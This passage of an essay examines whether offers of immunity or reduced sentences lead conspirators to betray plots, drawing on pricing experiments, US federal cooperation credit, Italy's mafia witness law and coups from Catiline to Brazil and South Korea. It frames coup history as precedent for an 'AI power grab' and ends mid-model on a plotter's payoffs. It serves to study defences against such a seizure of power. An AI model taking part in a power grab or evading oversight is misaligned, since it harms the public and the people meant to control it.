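The students also had nothing to fear from a partner they betrayed except lower profits. That fear alone seems to have discouraged cheating in 2012, so threats of violence or a ruined career should discourage it more. Nor did the students believe in what they were doing, so they lost only a few points by reporting a partner. Real plotters may feel that they are betraying friends or a cause. However, guilt gives some conspirators a reason to report their partners, which the students in the pricing games lacked.

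Every lab participant could also rely on the offer, whereas a real informant may doubt it. A participant who was the only one to report received the promised discount, and in the games by Bigoni and colleagues a report always led to conviction.

The most important difference between these experiments and an unfinished plot is what the reporter gives up. The students in Landeo and Spier's experiment had already secured the gains from their crime. Students in the pricing games could undercut a partner and report in the same round, keeping the extra profit. Someone who reports a coup before it happens gives up everything they stood to gain from it. Researchers could test this effect cheaply by paying the gains from a crime only if both partners stay silent until the end, and by letting the partners get to know each other first.

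## How cooperation credit works in criminal cases

Unlike the students in these experiments, a defendant in an American federal court who agrees to testify against accomplices can't know in advance what the help will earn. The prosecutor decides whether the help deserves credit, the judge decides how much, and both usually decide after the defendant has confessed.

### From arrest to a reduced sentence

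Suppose the police arrest the bookkeeper of a drug ring. Her crime carries a mandatory minimum of 120 months in prison, so the judge normally can't give her less. The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges don't have to follow, recommend 121 to 151 months.

Cooperation usually begins with a proffer session, according to Michael Lowe, a Dallas defence lawyer. The bookkeeper and her lawyer meet the prosecutor, and she describes what she knows so that the prosecutor can judge how useful it is. She normally gets a letter beforehand that limits how her words can be used against her. But the letter usually lets investigators follow up leads from what she says, so she may strengthen the case against herself and still get no deal.

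If the prosecutor wants a defendant's help, they sign a cooperation agreement. She typically pleads guilty and promises to tell the truth and to testify when asked. The prosecutor promises to request a lower sentence if her help is substantial, and may drop some charges. The court often delays sentencing until she has testified, so that she can still lose the chance of a lower sentence if she backs out.

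The prosecutor asks for a lower sentence in a motion under section 5K1.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution* requires a supervisor or committee to approve the motion first. The judge then chooses the reduction, considering how useful, truthful and timely the help was and whether it put the defendant or her family in danger.

This motion alone could cut the bookkeeper's sentence by only one month, from 121 months to the mandatory minimum of 120. Going below the minimum takes a separate motion under a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 3553(e), which the prosecutor can choose not to file. If the prosecutor files both motions and the judge grants the average reduction for drug traffickers who get this credit, the bookkeeper's sentence falls to about 59 months.

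She may also be able to help prosecutors after she is sentenced. Rule 35(b) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows the prosecutor to request a further cut, normally within a year of sentencing, and this too can take the sentence below the mandatory minimum.

| Step | Who decides | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proffer session | Prosecutor | Whether a deal will follow |
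| Cooperation agreement | Prosecutor and defendant | Whether the help will count as substantial |
| Section 5K1.1 motion | Prosecutor, with a supervisor's approval | Whether the judge will agree, and by how much |
| Section 3553(e) motion | Prosecutor | How far below the minimum the judge will go |
| Rule 35(b) motion | Prosecutor, then judge | Whether anyone will still need the defendant's help |

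A defendant who cooperates but gets no credit for it can rarely do much about it. Doyle (2022), in *Federal Mandatory Minimum Sentences*, explains that a court can order the prosecutor to file a motion for a lower sentence only if the refusal to file broke the plea agreement, rested on unconstitutional grounds or was in bad faith. Plea agreements usually leave the decision to the prosecutor. A plea agreement can specify an exact sentence, but the judge may reject the agreement. A promise from one federal prosecutor's office doesn't normally bind prosecutors elsewhere.

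The guidelines set no fixed discount for being the first to cooperate, but cooperating early can still matter a great deal. In the Saridakis insider-trading case, which Landeo and Spier use as an example, one accomplice paid a penalty of at least three times the profits, while the one who cooperated early paid none. These were civil penalties, though. The participants also had no published scale showing in advance what early cooperation would earn, so the case doesn't show that the prospect of a discount led the early cooperators to come forward.

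### Testimony the government can compel

The bookkeeper might instead refuse to talk, citing her constitutional right not to incriminate herself. With approval from a senior Justice Department official, the prosecutor can then ask a court to order her to testify. If she still refuses, a judge can jail her for contempt.

In return, 18 U.S.C. 6002 gives her the use immunity described at the start, which doesn't protect her if she lies or disobeys the order.

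Witnesses who had refused to answer a California grand jury's questions challenged the statute. They argued that only full immunity from prosecution would protect them, because investigators could use their answers in ways that nobody could trace. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument but put a heavy burden on prosecutors, who must prove that their evidence against a compelled witness comes from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

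That burden can defeat a strong case. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under use immunity in 1987, and a jury later convicted him of three crimes. An appeals court set the convictions aside because witnesses at his trial might have drawn on what he had told Congress, and the prosecutor eventually dropped the case. The Department of Justice's *Witness Immunity* also requires the Attorney General's written approval before anyone prosecutes a compelled witness for a closely related offence.

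This protection is much less useful to someone deciding whether to report a crime. It comes only with an order to testify, so a person who confesses voluntarily doesn't get it. The department also prefers to convict guilty witnesses before compelling them to testify, partly so that defence lawyers can't tell the jury that the witnesses made a deal to escape punishment.

Immunity laws have a long history in cases where only the guilty know what happened. The British Parliament passed one to get evidence against Bishop Atterbury, whom it tried for a treasonable conspiracy in 1723.

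Lawyers disagree about how far compulsion can replace deals. Department policy tells prosecutors to try ordering a witness to testify first if that would get them all the testimony they need. Richman, a former federal prosecutor, calls the idea of relying on compulsion "illusory" in *Cooperating Defendants* (1996), arguing that a witness who wants to protect accomplices has little to fear from a perjury charge, which is hard to prove and adds little to an already long sentence. I find this persuasive for hardened criminals, but an order might work better on a frightened employee with no criminal record.

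### How many defendants get credit, and how much

In fiscal year 2025, judges gave section 5K1.1 credit to 5,423 of 66,036 defendants, or 8.2%, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. The share was 11.1% in 2016. Immigration cases make up 38% of the total and almost never earn credit, so a change in the number of immigration cases can alone change the overall share. Excluding immigration cases, the share was 12.7% in 2025.

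The Commission's *Extent of §5K1.1 Substantial Assistance Departures by Type of Crime* reports an average reduction of 56% from the bottom of the guideline range and a median of 50%. The next table shows how credit varied by offence.

| Offence | Defendants | Share credited | Average reduction | Average sentence after credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bribery and corruption | 310 | 28.7% | 75.4% | 12 months |
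| Antitrust | 18 | 27.8% | 76.0% | 2 months |
| Money laundering | 1,368 | 23.5% | 65.2% | 40 months |
| Murder | 405 | 20.5% | 53.2% | 112 months |
| Drug trafficking | 16,212 | 19.5% | 51.5% | 68 months |
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 5,044 | 13.8% | 68.9% | 16 months |
| National defence | 273 | 9.9% | 69.9% | 18 months |
| Immigration | 24,927 | 0.8% | 49.5% | 19 months |

Cooperation credit is most common for crimes that people tend to commit together and in secret. Drug trafficking accounts for 58% of it. Most of the national defence cases concern illegal arms exports, so they offer little guidance on plots against the government.

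A defendant considering cooperation shouldn't expect the average reduction, because the figures leave out people who tried to help and got no motion. If the bookkeeper thinks she has a 70% chance of getting a motion, and expects it to halve her sentence, her expected reduction is 35%. The figures also leave out people whose help was so valuable that prosecutors never charged them, so they understate how rewarding cooperation can be.

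The share of defendants who get credit for cooperating varies widely by district. Judges credited 35.7% of defendants in North Dakota and 0.4% in South Dakota. In North Carolina, the share was 22.6% in the eastern district and 5.4% in the middle one. Different mixes of crime explain some of this variation. The figures also cover only original sentences, so they understate credit in districts where prosecutors prefer to reward cooperation later, under Rule 35(b). Even so, conspirators would struggle to predict what cooperation would earn them, whereas a company that meets the conditions of the antitrust leniency program knows that it will avoid charges.

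### Italy's 1991 law for mafia witnesses

Two Italian mafia trials show how much insiders can add to a prosecution. Sixty-four people from the Sicilian town of Corleone went on trial in 1969 over a mafia war with more than fifty murders. Someone tampered with the evidence, witnesses were afraid, and no mafia member testified. The court acquitted all 64. In the Palermo Maxi Trial, which ended in 1987, the court convicted 360 of 474 defendants. Much of the crucial evidence came from two mafia members, Tommaso Buscetta and Salvatore Contorno.

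Few mafia members cooperated until 1991, when Italy introduced lighter sentences for those who gave useful information, along with a program to protect them. Over a thousand have since cooperated. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) studied the law's effects by comparing mafia crimes with similar crimes it didn't cover.

They counted murders to measure deterrence. This avoids a problem in research on cartels, because nearly all murders come to light whether or not anyone confesses. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991, then fell to 119 by 2007. The pattern was similar in four provinces with different mafia groups, so the end of a single gang war probably doesn't explain the fall.

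The law can't explain all of the fall in mafia murders, though. There were about half as many mafia murders as other intentional murders in 1991, and about a fifth as many in 2007. Those proportions imply that other murders also fell by more than half, which suggests a broader cause. But Acconcia and colleagues found no downward trend in murders in the regions with the least organized crime, and bank robberies became more common during the 1990s.

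To measure the effect on prosecutions, they divided the number of prosecutions by the number of crimes the police reported. Insiders give their information to prosecutors, not the police, so their evidence should raise this ratio. For mafia membership, the ratio jumped in 1992 and eventually reached about 2. For membership of an ordinary criminal group, whose members couldn't get the new discounts, it stayed around 1.

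This fits the idea that insiders exposed crimes the police had missed, but other things changed at the same time. The state increased the penalties for mafia members who didn't cooperate. The mafia then murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the judges who had prepared the Maxi Trial, and the government responded in 1992 with a wider crackdown. Local data on prosecutions begin only in 1993, so Acconcia and colleagues couldn't test whether the law itself caused the change.

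The data on why members cooperate are better. Between 2000 and 2007, in the districts with the most mafia activity, fewer members came forward when courts acquitted a larger share of mafia defendants. This is what we would expect if members cooperate out of the fear of prosecution that Harrington describes. Cooperation also leads to convictions, so causation could run the other way, but the result held up in a further test designed to address this.

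Some people refused every offer. Totò Riina, Bernardo Provenzano and several other bosses stayed silent despite multiple life sentences, saying they were protecting their honour. The Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, which recruits mainly among blood relatives, had only 95 former members among the 833 participants in the protection program at the end of 2008. The Sicilian mafia and the Camorra, based around Naples, each accounted for roughly a third. Calabria also had fewer mafia convictions than Sicily or the Camorra's home region, which probably explains part of the gap. Strong family loyalty is a plausible reason for the rest, and it matches the theory that mild offers work poorly on people who trust each other.

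### False testimony

A witness who can save years in prison by incriminating someone has a reason to lie. Richman worries less about prosecutors who ask for false testimony than about witnesses who add details they think the prosecutor wants to hear. A prosecutor who could check every detail probably wouldn't have needed the witness. Richman cites as a warning the El Rukn gang cases in Chicago, which collapsed in the 1990s after the prosecution team grew too close to its cooperating witnesses.

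Prosecutors reply that experience helps them spot lies, and that a witness who is caught lying can lose the deal. Defence lawyers can also tell the jury what the witness stands to gain. These safeguards offer little reassurance when the jury has only one person's word against another's. Richman found no hard data on how often cooperating witnesses lie, and thought the true rate lay between what prosecutors and defence lawyers believed.

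Independent evidence is a better safeguard. If the bookkeeper says that her boss ordered a payment on a certain day, bank records can support or contradict her. This still leaves the risk that cooperators will reveal as little as possible about themselves and their friends, which Richman considers greater than the risk that they will invent things. Bank records can confirm the payment without revealing that the bookkeeper left out her brother's involvement.

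Someone who reports a crime before any investigation can't tailor the story to a prosecutor's theory, because no prosecutor has one yet. But they could still invent a conspiracy to ruin a rival or collect a reward, so an early report needs independent evidence just as much as one made during an investigation.

### Better deals for the guiltiest

Cooperation credit depends on how useful a person's information is, so a leader can get a better deal than a courier who knows almost nothing. American law reduces this disparity for some drug offenders through the "safety valve". Doyle explains that it lets a judge ignore the mandatory minimum for a nonviolent, low-level offender with a limited criminal record who tells the government everything they know, even if the information is useless. The judge doesn't need the prosecutor's approval, and leaders don't qualify.

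Rewarding the leader may also deter more crime. Kobayashi (1992), in *Deterrence with Multiple Defendants*, showed that giving the guiltiest defendant the lowest penalty can maximize deterrence if that person is the most likely to be convicted anyway and the best able to help convict the others.

Suppose a leader and a courier each face 10 years if convicted. If neither testifies, the leader has a 60% chance of conviction and the courier a 20% chance. The courier's testimony would raise the leader's chance to 70%, while the leader's testimony would raise the courier's to 90%. Each will accept a deal no worse than the sentence they would expect at trial if neither testified.

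| | Leader's expected sentence | Courier's expected sentence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 6 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Deal with the courier | 7 years | 2 years | 9 years |
| Deal with the leader | 6 years | 9 years | 15 years |

The deal with the leader leaves the courier with the longer sentence, which looks unfair. But anyone who foresees this outcome will be much more reluctant to work as a courier, and a leader can't do much without couriers.

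The argument depends on the evidence against the leader being strong. Suppose the leader stays away from the drugs and has only a 10% chance of conviction, while the courier was caught red-handed and has a 60% chance. If each person's testimony is as powerful as before, a deal with the leader produces a total of 10 years and a deal with the courier produces 13. Richman thinks the second case is more common, with witnesses from the lower or middle ranks helping to convict leaders whom the police could not otherwise reach. The choice between the leader and a subordinate should therefore depend on who would be harder to convict without a deal. A rule that always excludes leaders, or always favours them, will sometimes pick the wrong person.

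Generous deals can also make it easier to recruit people for a crime. In the model by Acconcia and colleagues, recruits who expect a light sentence for testifying will join for lower pay. Leniency can similarly insure cartel members against conviction. A generous deal for subordinates is therefore worthwhile only if the added danger to the boss outweighs the boss's savings on wages.

### Fear of violence

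A sentencing discount does little to persuade someone who expects to be killed for taking it. Acconcia and colleagues conclude that the more severely a group can retaliate against informants, the more generous the offer has to be, and that sometimes even complete freedom from punishment isn't enough without a reward. They also point out that members have less reason to talk if corrupt officials help the group retaliate. That would be a serious problem for anyone reporting a plot that included police or intelligence officers.

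Protection programs reduce the danger but can't remove it. Buscetta lived in the United States under a new identity, but taking a new identity is a large sacrifice for someone with a family and a profession. Testifying at trial also makes secrecy difficult because it publicly identifies the informant.

Leaders can also discourage cooperation without violence. Richman describes criminal bosses who provided their subordinates with lawyers, and the lawyers advised against cooperating. A company that pays for its employees' lawyers could create a similar conflict of interest, even unintentionally. Independent legal advice may therefore matter almost as much to a company insider as physical protection.

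### Why most credit comes after an arrest

Italian mafia members rarely cooperated before they were under investigation, and the bookkeeper's choice shows why. While nobody suspects her, she might see a 10% chance of conviction. She would then serve an average of about 12 months in prison if she stayed silent, but about 60 if she confessed in return for a halved sentence. After her arrest, with a 90% chance of conviction, the average for staying silent rises to about 109 months, which makes the same deal attractive.

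Once prosecutors know who the suspects are, they can also put pressure on them in ways that were impossible before. *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma* argues that if defendants all refused to plead guilty, they would often overwhelm a prosecutor with limited resources. Prosecutors avoid this by choosing whom to approach and when, so that each defendant has a reason to abandon the others.

Until November 2025, section 5K2.16 of the US sentencing guidelines allowed a lower sentence for someone who voluntarily disclosed an offence that the authorities would probably not have discovered. The Sentencing Commission then deleted it, along with almost all the other grounds for departing from the guidelines, as its *Annotated 2025 Chapter 5* records. The reduction for helping to catch others survived, according to The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect*. Judges can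 still reward an early confession, and the Commission didn't intend the change to affect sentences, but the guidelines no longer give undetected offenders a reason to come forward.

Credit offered after an arrest can still deter some people from taking part, as late confessions by cartel members can. The fall in mafia murders is consistent with this, but the evidence that insiders help to convict their accomplices is much stronger. Such credit helps against an unfinished plot only if the police arrest someone before the plot succeeds. To get the bookkeeper to come forward while her chance of conviction was still only 10%, prosecutors would have to promise to cut her sentence by more than 90%, and she would have to believe them.

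## What happened when states offered pardons to plotters

In 63 BC the Roman Senate promised a full pardon and money to anyone who informed on a plot to seize the state. According to the best-known ancient account, none of the plotters accepted.

Plots against governments are the closest precedents for an AI power grab. An offer made before the attempt has to compete with what the plotter stands to gain if the plot succeeds, while a deal made after it has failed is much like a deal with any other arrested defendant.

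### The conspiracy of Catiline

Catiline was an indebted aristocrat who had failed several times to become consul, one of the two heads of the Roman government elected each year. The historian Sallust wrote about twenty years later, in *Catiline's War*, that Catiline promised his followers cancelled debts, action against the rich, public offices and plunder.

Late in October 63 BC, news reached Rome that one of Catiline's allies had taken the field with an army to the north. According to Sallust, the Senate then offered a pardon and 200,000 sesterces, half the fortune needed to rank as a Roman knight, to any free man who informed on the plot. A slave who informed would get freedom and 100,000 sesterces. After Catiline left to join the army, the Senate also promised to spare any of his men who laid down their arms by a certain date, unless a court had already convicted them of a capital crime.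 Sallust writes that the reward produced no informers and that nobody deserted the camp.

Sallust blames disaffection that had spread through the city like a disease. Debt may explain at least as well why no one took the reward. A senator who owed a million sesterces would still have been ruined after collecting it, whereas Catiline promised to cancel the debt. The offer also came late, when Catiline already had an army and his followers had some reason to think he might win.

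Cicero, one of the consuls that year, nevertheless learned most of the plan from four sources.

| Informant | Part in the plot | When they talked | What they got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quintus Curius (through Fulvia) | Member | Before the Senate's offer, and again as the plot developed | Private promises, and a public reward that he later lost |
| Envoys of the Allobroges | Outsiders whom the plotters tried to recruit | After the offer | A reward |
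| Titus Volturcius | Courier who had joined days earlier | After his arrest | Safety and a reward |
| Lucius Tarquinius | Supposedly on his way to join Catiline | After his arrest | Prison |

Curius was running out of money to spend on his mistress, Fulvia, and began to boast about the riches he would soon have. She repeated what she had heard without naming him. When Cicero became consul, he made Curius a series of promises through her, and Sallust says that Curius then revealed Catiline's plans. Curius later warned that two conspirators were coming to murder Cicero at home on the pretence of a social call, and Cicero's household refused to let them in. Cicero also won over his fellow consul, Antonius, whom Catiline had counted on as an ally, by giving him the province that Cicero was due to govern.

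These private deals succeeded where the public offer failed. Cicero could find out what each man wanted, and Curius could keep attending meetings because the other plotters didn't know he had talked.

The plotters wanted help in the war from the Allobroges, a people from Gaul whose envoys had debts of their own. Sallust describes the envoys weighing what they might win with Catiline against the government's greater strength and its "certain rewards". They chose the government and reported the plot to their Roman patron, who told Cicero. Cicero had them pretend to be enthusiastic and ask the leading plotters for a sealed, written oath to take home. Three of the four men they asked agreed.

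Troops stopped the envoys on a bridge outside Rome, along with Volturcius, who was carrying a letter to Catiline. Volturcius lied to the Senate until it guaranteed his safety, and then confessed. He knew little that the envoys didn't. The letters mattered more than his confession, because the conspirators had to admit that the seals were theirs.

The next day Tarquinius asked for the same guarantee and told much the same story, but added that Marcus Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, had sent him to encourage Catiline. Some senators didn't believe this. Others did but didn't want to provoke such a powerful man, and many had obligations to him. The Senate declared the testimony false and kept Tarquinius in prison.

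Curius had a similar experience. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar*, the Senate voted him money for being the first to disclose the plot. He then accused Caesar, who appealed to Cicero to confirm that he too had volunteered details of the plot. Curius lost the reward. Both accusations may have been false, so the Senate had some reason to be careful. But an honest informer would have had good reason not to name a powerful accomplice.

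The published offer seems to have influenced outsiders who had not yet committed themselves. The members who talked did so because they were approached privately or arrested, and none of the leaders defected.

### Wilkinson's betrayal of Burr

In 1806, James Wilkinson, the commanding general of the US Army, reported a plot in which he was a leading participant, without any published offer of a pardon. He had discussed the plans at length with Aaron Burr, who had been vice president until the previous year and was gathering men and boats along the Ohio River. Historians still disagree about whether Burr meant to break off the western states, invade Spanish Mexico or do both.

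In October a messenger brought Wilkinson a coded letter in which Burr announced that the operation was under way. About two weeks later, Wilkinson wrote to warn President Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson received the warning on 25 November and issued a proclamation against the expedition two days later. The authorities captured Burr early in 1807.

Wilkinson's choice fits the race-to-report theory quite well. A federal attorney in Kentucky had been sending Jefferson warnings since the start of the year, and newspapers were speculating about Burr, so the chance of exposure was rising. Dozens of people knew parts of the plan, and any of them could have named Wilkinson. He could also do more than any of them to stop the plan, since Burr was relying on the army to cooperate or at least stay out of the way.

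Wilkinson kept his command and became the main witness against Burr. He had altered his copy of the coded letter to hide his own involvement, and the grand jury came within a couple of votes of indicting him too. The court acquitted Burr of treason. Wilkinson had also been taking money from Spain for years, but investigators failed to prove it in his lifetime.

A rule that denied immunity to leaders might have excluded Wilkinson and so prevented the defection that did most to end the plot. But sparing him left an untrustworthy general in charge of the army. Jefferson probably made the right choice if Wilkinson would otherwise have joined Burr, but nobody can be sure he would have.

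### Laws that spare plotters who turn back in time

Some countries have written the offer into their criminal codes, so it applies before anyone knows a plot exists. Without such a rule, someone who has already committed treason by planning a coup has little legal reason to stop. The nineteenth-century jurist Franz von Liszt described rules that reward turning back as a golden bridge for the offender's retreat.

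German law normally lets people escape punishment if they voluntarily abandon an attempted crime. This rule doesn't help someone who attempts a coup, because the law treats high treason as complete from the moment of the attempt. Section 83a of the Criminal Code (English text published by juris) therefore lets a court reduce or waive the penalty for plotters who voluntarily stop and either prevent the coup or substantially reduce the danger that others will carry it out. If the danger disappears for some other reason, a serious effort to remove it is enough.

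South Korea's rule is simpler. Under article 90 of the Criminal Act, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, anyone who plans an insurrection faces at least three years in prison. If they turn themselves in before the insurrection happens, the court must reduce or waive the punishment.

| | Germany | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for planning | Usually 1–10 years | At least 3 years |
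| What the plotter must do | Stop, and prevent the coup or substantially reduce the danger | Turn themselves in before it happens |
| What the court does | *May* reduce or waive the penalty | *Must* reduce or waive the penalty |
| Only for the first to report? | No | No |

Korean law guarantees a plotter who turns back a reduced sentence, but a complete waiver is up to the court. Reducing a fixed prison term under the Korean code means halving it, so the minimum falls from three years to 18 months. In Germany, a plotter who turns back isn't guaranteed any reduction. Neither law gives the certainty that the American antitrust program has offered companies since 1993.

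These laws also give plotters much less reason to race to come forward. A Korean plotter who trusts the others can wait until the night before the coup and still qualify, as long as nobody else has already led the police to the group. If only the first to come forward could benefit, the others would have less reason to stop. That matters more here than in a cartel case, because an antitrust authority usually needs one good confession, while a government facing a coup wants as many people as possible to walk away, including those who change their minds at the last minute.

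The German rule requires more than a confession, which is sensible if the aim is to prevent the coup. But it leaves a junior plotter unsure how much would be enough. Someone who knows only one name and one meeting place might report both and later learn that the court didn't think this had reduced the danger much.

### Deals after failed coups in Brazil and South Korea

A Brazilian law resembles antitrust leniency. Prosecutors can decline to charge a member of a criminal organization who reveals a crime they didn't know about, if that member is the first to cooperate and isn't the leader. Nobody is known to have used the law to expose the plot to keep President Jair Bolsonaro in power after he lost the 2022 election.

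Lieutenant Colonel Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's personal aide, was the insider who eventually talked. Police arrested him in May 2023 over forged vaccination records, and he agreed to cooperate that September, eight months after Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília. He testified that Bolsonaro had read and edited a draft decree for overturning the election.

The Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in September 2025. Walter Braga Netto, his running mate and former defence minister, got 26 years. Cid, the aide who cooperated, got two years, which he could serve outside prison under restrictions. Cooperation does not explain the whole gap, because the other two were leaders, but the next shortest sentence in the group was about 16 years.

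Cid had asked for a full pardon, which the court refused. He had also given his evidence in pieces. In November 2024, after police recovered deleted files that contradicted his account, he was called back before a judge who could have cancelled the deal. Cid then said that Braga Netto had handed over cash for the operation. The chief prosecutor later argued that Cid had withheld so much that he deserved only a one-third reduction in his sentence. Richman had worried about this kind of concealment. The threat of losing the deal seems to have helped, but only because the police had other evidence to compare with Cid's story.

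The heads of the army and air force could have exposed the plot much earlier. They testified that Bolsonaro had discussed the plan with them in late 2022 and that they had refused to take part. Neither disclosed it publicly at the time. Their refusal probably did more to stop the coup than any later confession, but refusing alone left the organizers free to look for support elsewhere.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Lawmakers got past soldiers and police blockading the National Assembly and voted within hours to end martial law (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In February 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and he has appealed.

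Article 90 was in force throughout the planning, but no planner is known to have used it, though they had enough time. Prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. In December 2026 an appeals court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The court also gave prison terms to Yoon's defence minister and to Yeo In-hyung, who ran the military's counterintelligence command. That command was responsible for investigating insurrection within the armed forces, so an officer who followed the normal procedure might have reported the plot to one of the plotters.

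Most ministers had no such opportunity. Kim reports that Yoon called 11 of them to his office shortly before he went on television, and several participants later testified that he simply told them his decision.

*Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders in September 2026. Only Kwak Jong-keun, the former head of the Special Warfare Command, didn't deny intending to take part. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (Choi, 2026), a Korean-language court report, gives the sentences prosecutors requested.

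| Commander | Prosecutors requested | Sentence | Sentence as a share of the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeo In-hyung (counterintelligence) | 30 years | 18 years | 60% |
| Lee Jin-woo (defence of the capital) | 30 years | 15 years | 50% |
| Moon Sang-ho (intelligence) | 20 years | 12 years | 60% |
| Park An-su (army chief of staff) | 25 years | 10 years | 40% |
| Kwak Jong-keun (special forces) | 20 years | 9 years | 45% |

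According to Choi, the court found that Kwak had taken the most active role in sending special forces to the Assembly and trying to prevent the vote. It gave him credit for submitting a written statement early in the investigation and testifying consistently afterwards. It also reduced his sentence for cooperating, as required by the law that set up the special prosecutor's investigation.

The size of Kwak's discount is hard to judge from this table. He got only a year less than Park, but the court didn't find enough evidence that Park had joined the planning. Prosecutors may also have taken Kwak's help into account when they requested 20 years. It is more revealing that Kwak got a shorter sentence than two officers he outranked, who had led troops from his command to the Assembly. Yun (2026), in *법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고*, reports that another panel of judges gave them 12 years and 10 years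 in August.

Nine years is still a long sentence for the most cooperative of the five commanders. Parliament also passed the special prosecutor law months after martial law failed, so its promise couldn't have affected anyone's decision to join. Future plotters in both countries now know that someone in the inner circle may testify if they lose. That should discourage people who think losing is likely, but it gives a group that expects to win little reason for doubt.

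### Why people stay with the expected winner

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that coups are mostly contests over expectations. As Orbach summarizes the theory in a review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), officers tend to back whichever side they think most other officers will back, even if they dislike it, because being on the losing side is dangerous. Singh based the theory on a database of known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and on interviews in Ghana, where most of the officers he asked said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

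An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an offer of immunity. An officer must either join a coup or report it. Joining is worth 20 if the coup succeeds and −20 if it fails. Reporting is also worth −20 if the coup succeeds, since the new rulers will punish the informer. If the coup fails, reporting with immunity is worth 0. The example assumes that one officer's choice has little effect on the outcome.

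| Offer to the officer | Joining is better if the coup's chance of success is above |
| --- | --- |
| None (informers lose 20 like everyone else) | 0% |
| Immunity | 33% |
| Immunity plus a reward of 20 | 50% |
| Immunity plus a reward of 60 | 67% |

Tripling the reward raises the threshold by only 17 percentage points, because the government can pay only if it survives.

An officer gains more from reporting a coup if the report makes the coup less likely to succeed. If the report would halve the coup's chance of success, immunity alone raises the threshold from 33% to 40%. Offers should therefore work best on people whose defection would seriously damage the plot, as Wilkinson's did.

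*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups in a similar way and reaches a related conclusion. In the model, a person's weight comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, so extra ordinary supporters add nothing. Because the winners purge the losers, undecided people hurry to choose a side instead of letting others take the risks. This resembles a cartel member's fear that another member will confess first, except that the fear of being purged can push people towards the conspiracy as easily as towards the authorities.

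In Capozza's model, a reputation for brutality helps plotters up to a point, because it makes opposing them more frightening. Beyond that point, people decide a regime that brutal isn't worth joining. A pardon counters the plotters' threats only if people believe the government will survive to honour it.

Catiline's army behaved much as this theory predicts. The promise of impunity had no effect while his prospects looked reasonable, but many of his men deserted after they learned that the Senate had executed five leading conspirators in Rome.

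Governments can make an offer of pardon more attractive by persuading plotters that others are already leaving. Boris Yeltsin's side created that impression during the 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Singh, as cited by Orbach, the plotters had far more force, but Yeltsin's supporters convinced the public and the army that soldiers were abandoning the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament. A public offer of pardon could help create the same impression, but it could have the opposite effect if people read it as a sign that the government is afraid.

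Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and relies too heavily on cases from Ghana. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944, both sides assumed that most soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. Support collapsed once the radio announced he had survived. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers had a real chance until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. Expectations still decided both cases, but those expectations depended on what soldiers believed in as well as who had more troops.

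The 1944 plot also shows how people behave when they can't trust a regime to spare them. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein turned down an approach from the plotters in 1943 but didn't report it. General Friedrich Fromm knew of the plot and tolerated it, but when it failed, he had its leaders shot that night, probably to keep them from implicating him. The regime executed him anyway in 1945. A believable promise of immunity would have given Fromm more reason to keep those witnesses alive.

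### The plots that historians never see

The known cases are a biased sample. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, but its definition covers only "illegal and overt attempts". This excludes plots that ended because a member reported them before anyone acted.

Suppose 100 groups plan a coup. Insiders report 60 of them in time to stop them, and the other 40 go ahead. Someone informs at the last moment in 4 of those 40. A researcher who has only the list of overt attempts would find informers in 10% of plots, although the true figure is 64%.

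Other gaps make informers look more common than they are. A plot usually leaves no record if its members abandon it or nobody betrays it. Governments also invent or exaggerate plots to get rid of opponents. Sallust repeats a story that Catiline's followers sealed their oath by drinking human blood mixed with wine, but he adds that some people thought Cicero's defenders had made it up to justify the executions.

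Plotters' caution also biases the record. Capozza argues that coups succeed about half the time because organizers wait until the odds justify the risk, so the success rate reflects their standards more than the strength of governments. Organizers who doubt their partners presumably wait longer or give up. The coups on record therefore come disproportionately from groups whose members trusted one another, and a pardon should have the least effect on those groups. If the threat of betrayal has deterred other organizers, their plots are missing from the count.

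## Whether immunity would break up an AI power grab

In Landeo and Spier's work, the crime was already finished, and the person who reported it kept whatever it had brought in. Someone who reports a power grab before it happens gives up what they would have gained from it, so the same promise of immunity gives them less reason to talk.

### What loyalty is worth to a plotter

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, four quantities matter to each member of a plot:

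- *V* is what success would be worth to that member.
- *s* is the chance that the plot succeeds if no member reports it. It already allows for baseline detection.
- *F* is the penalty the member pays if the plot fails or another member reports it.
- *q* is the chance that another member reports first.

If nobody else reports, staying in the plot is worth *sV* − (1 − *s*)*F* on average. If somebody does, it costs *F*. Staying is therefore worth:

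(1 − *q*) × [*sV* − (1 − *s*)*F*] − *qF*

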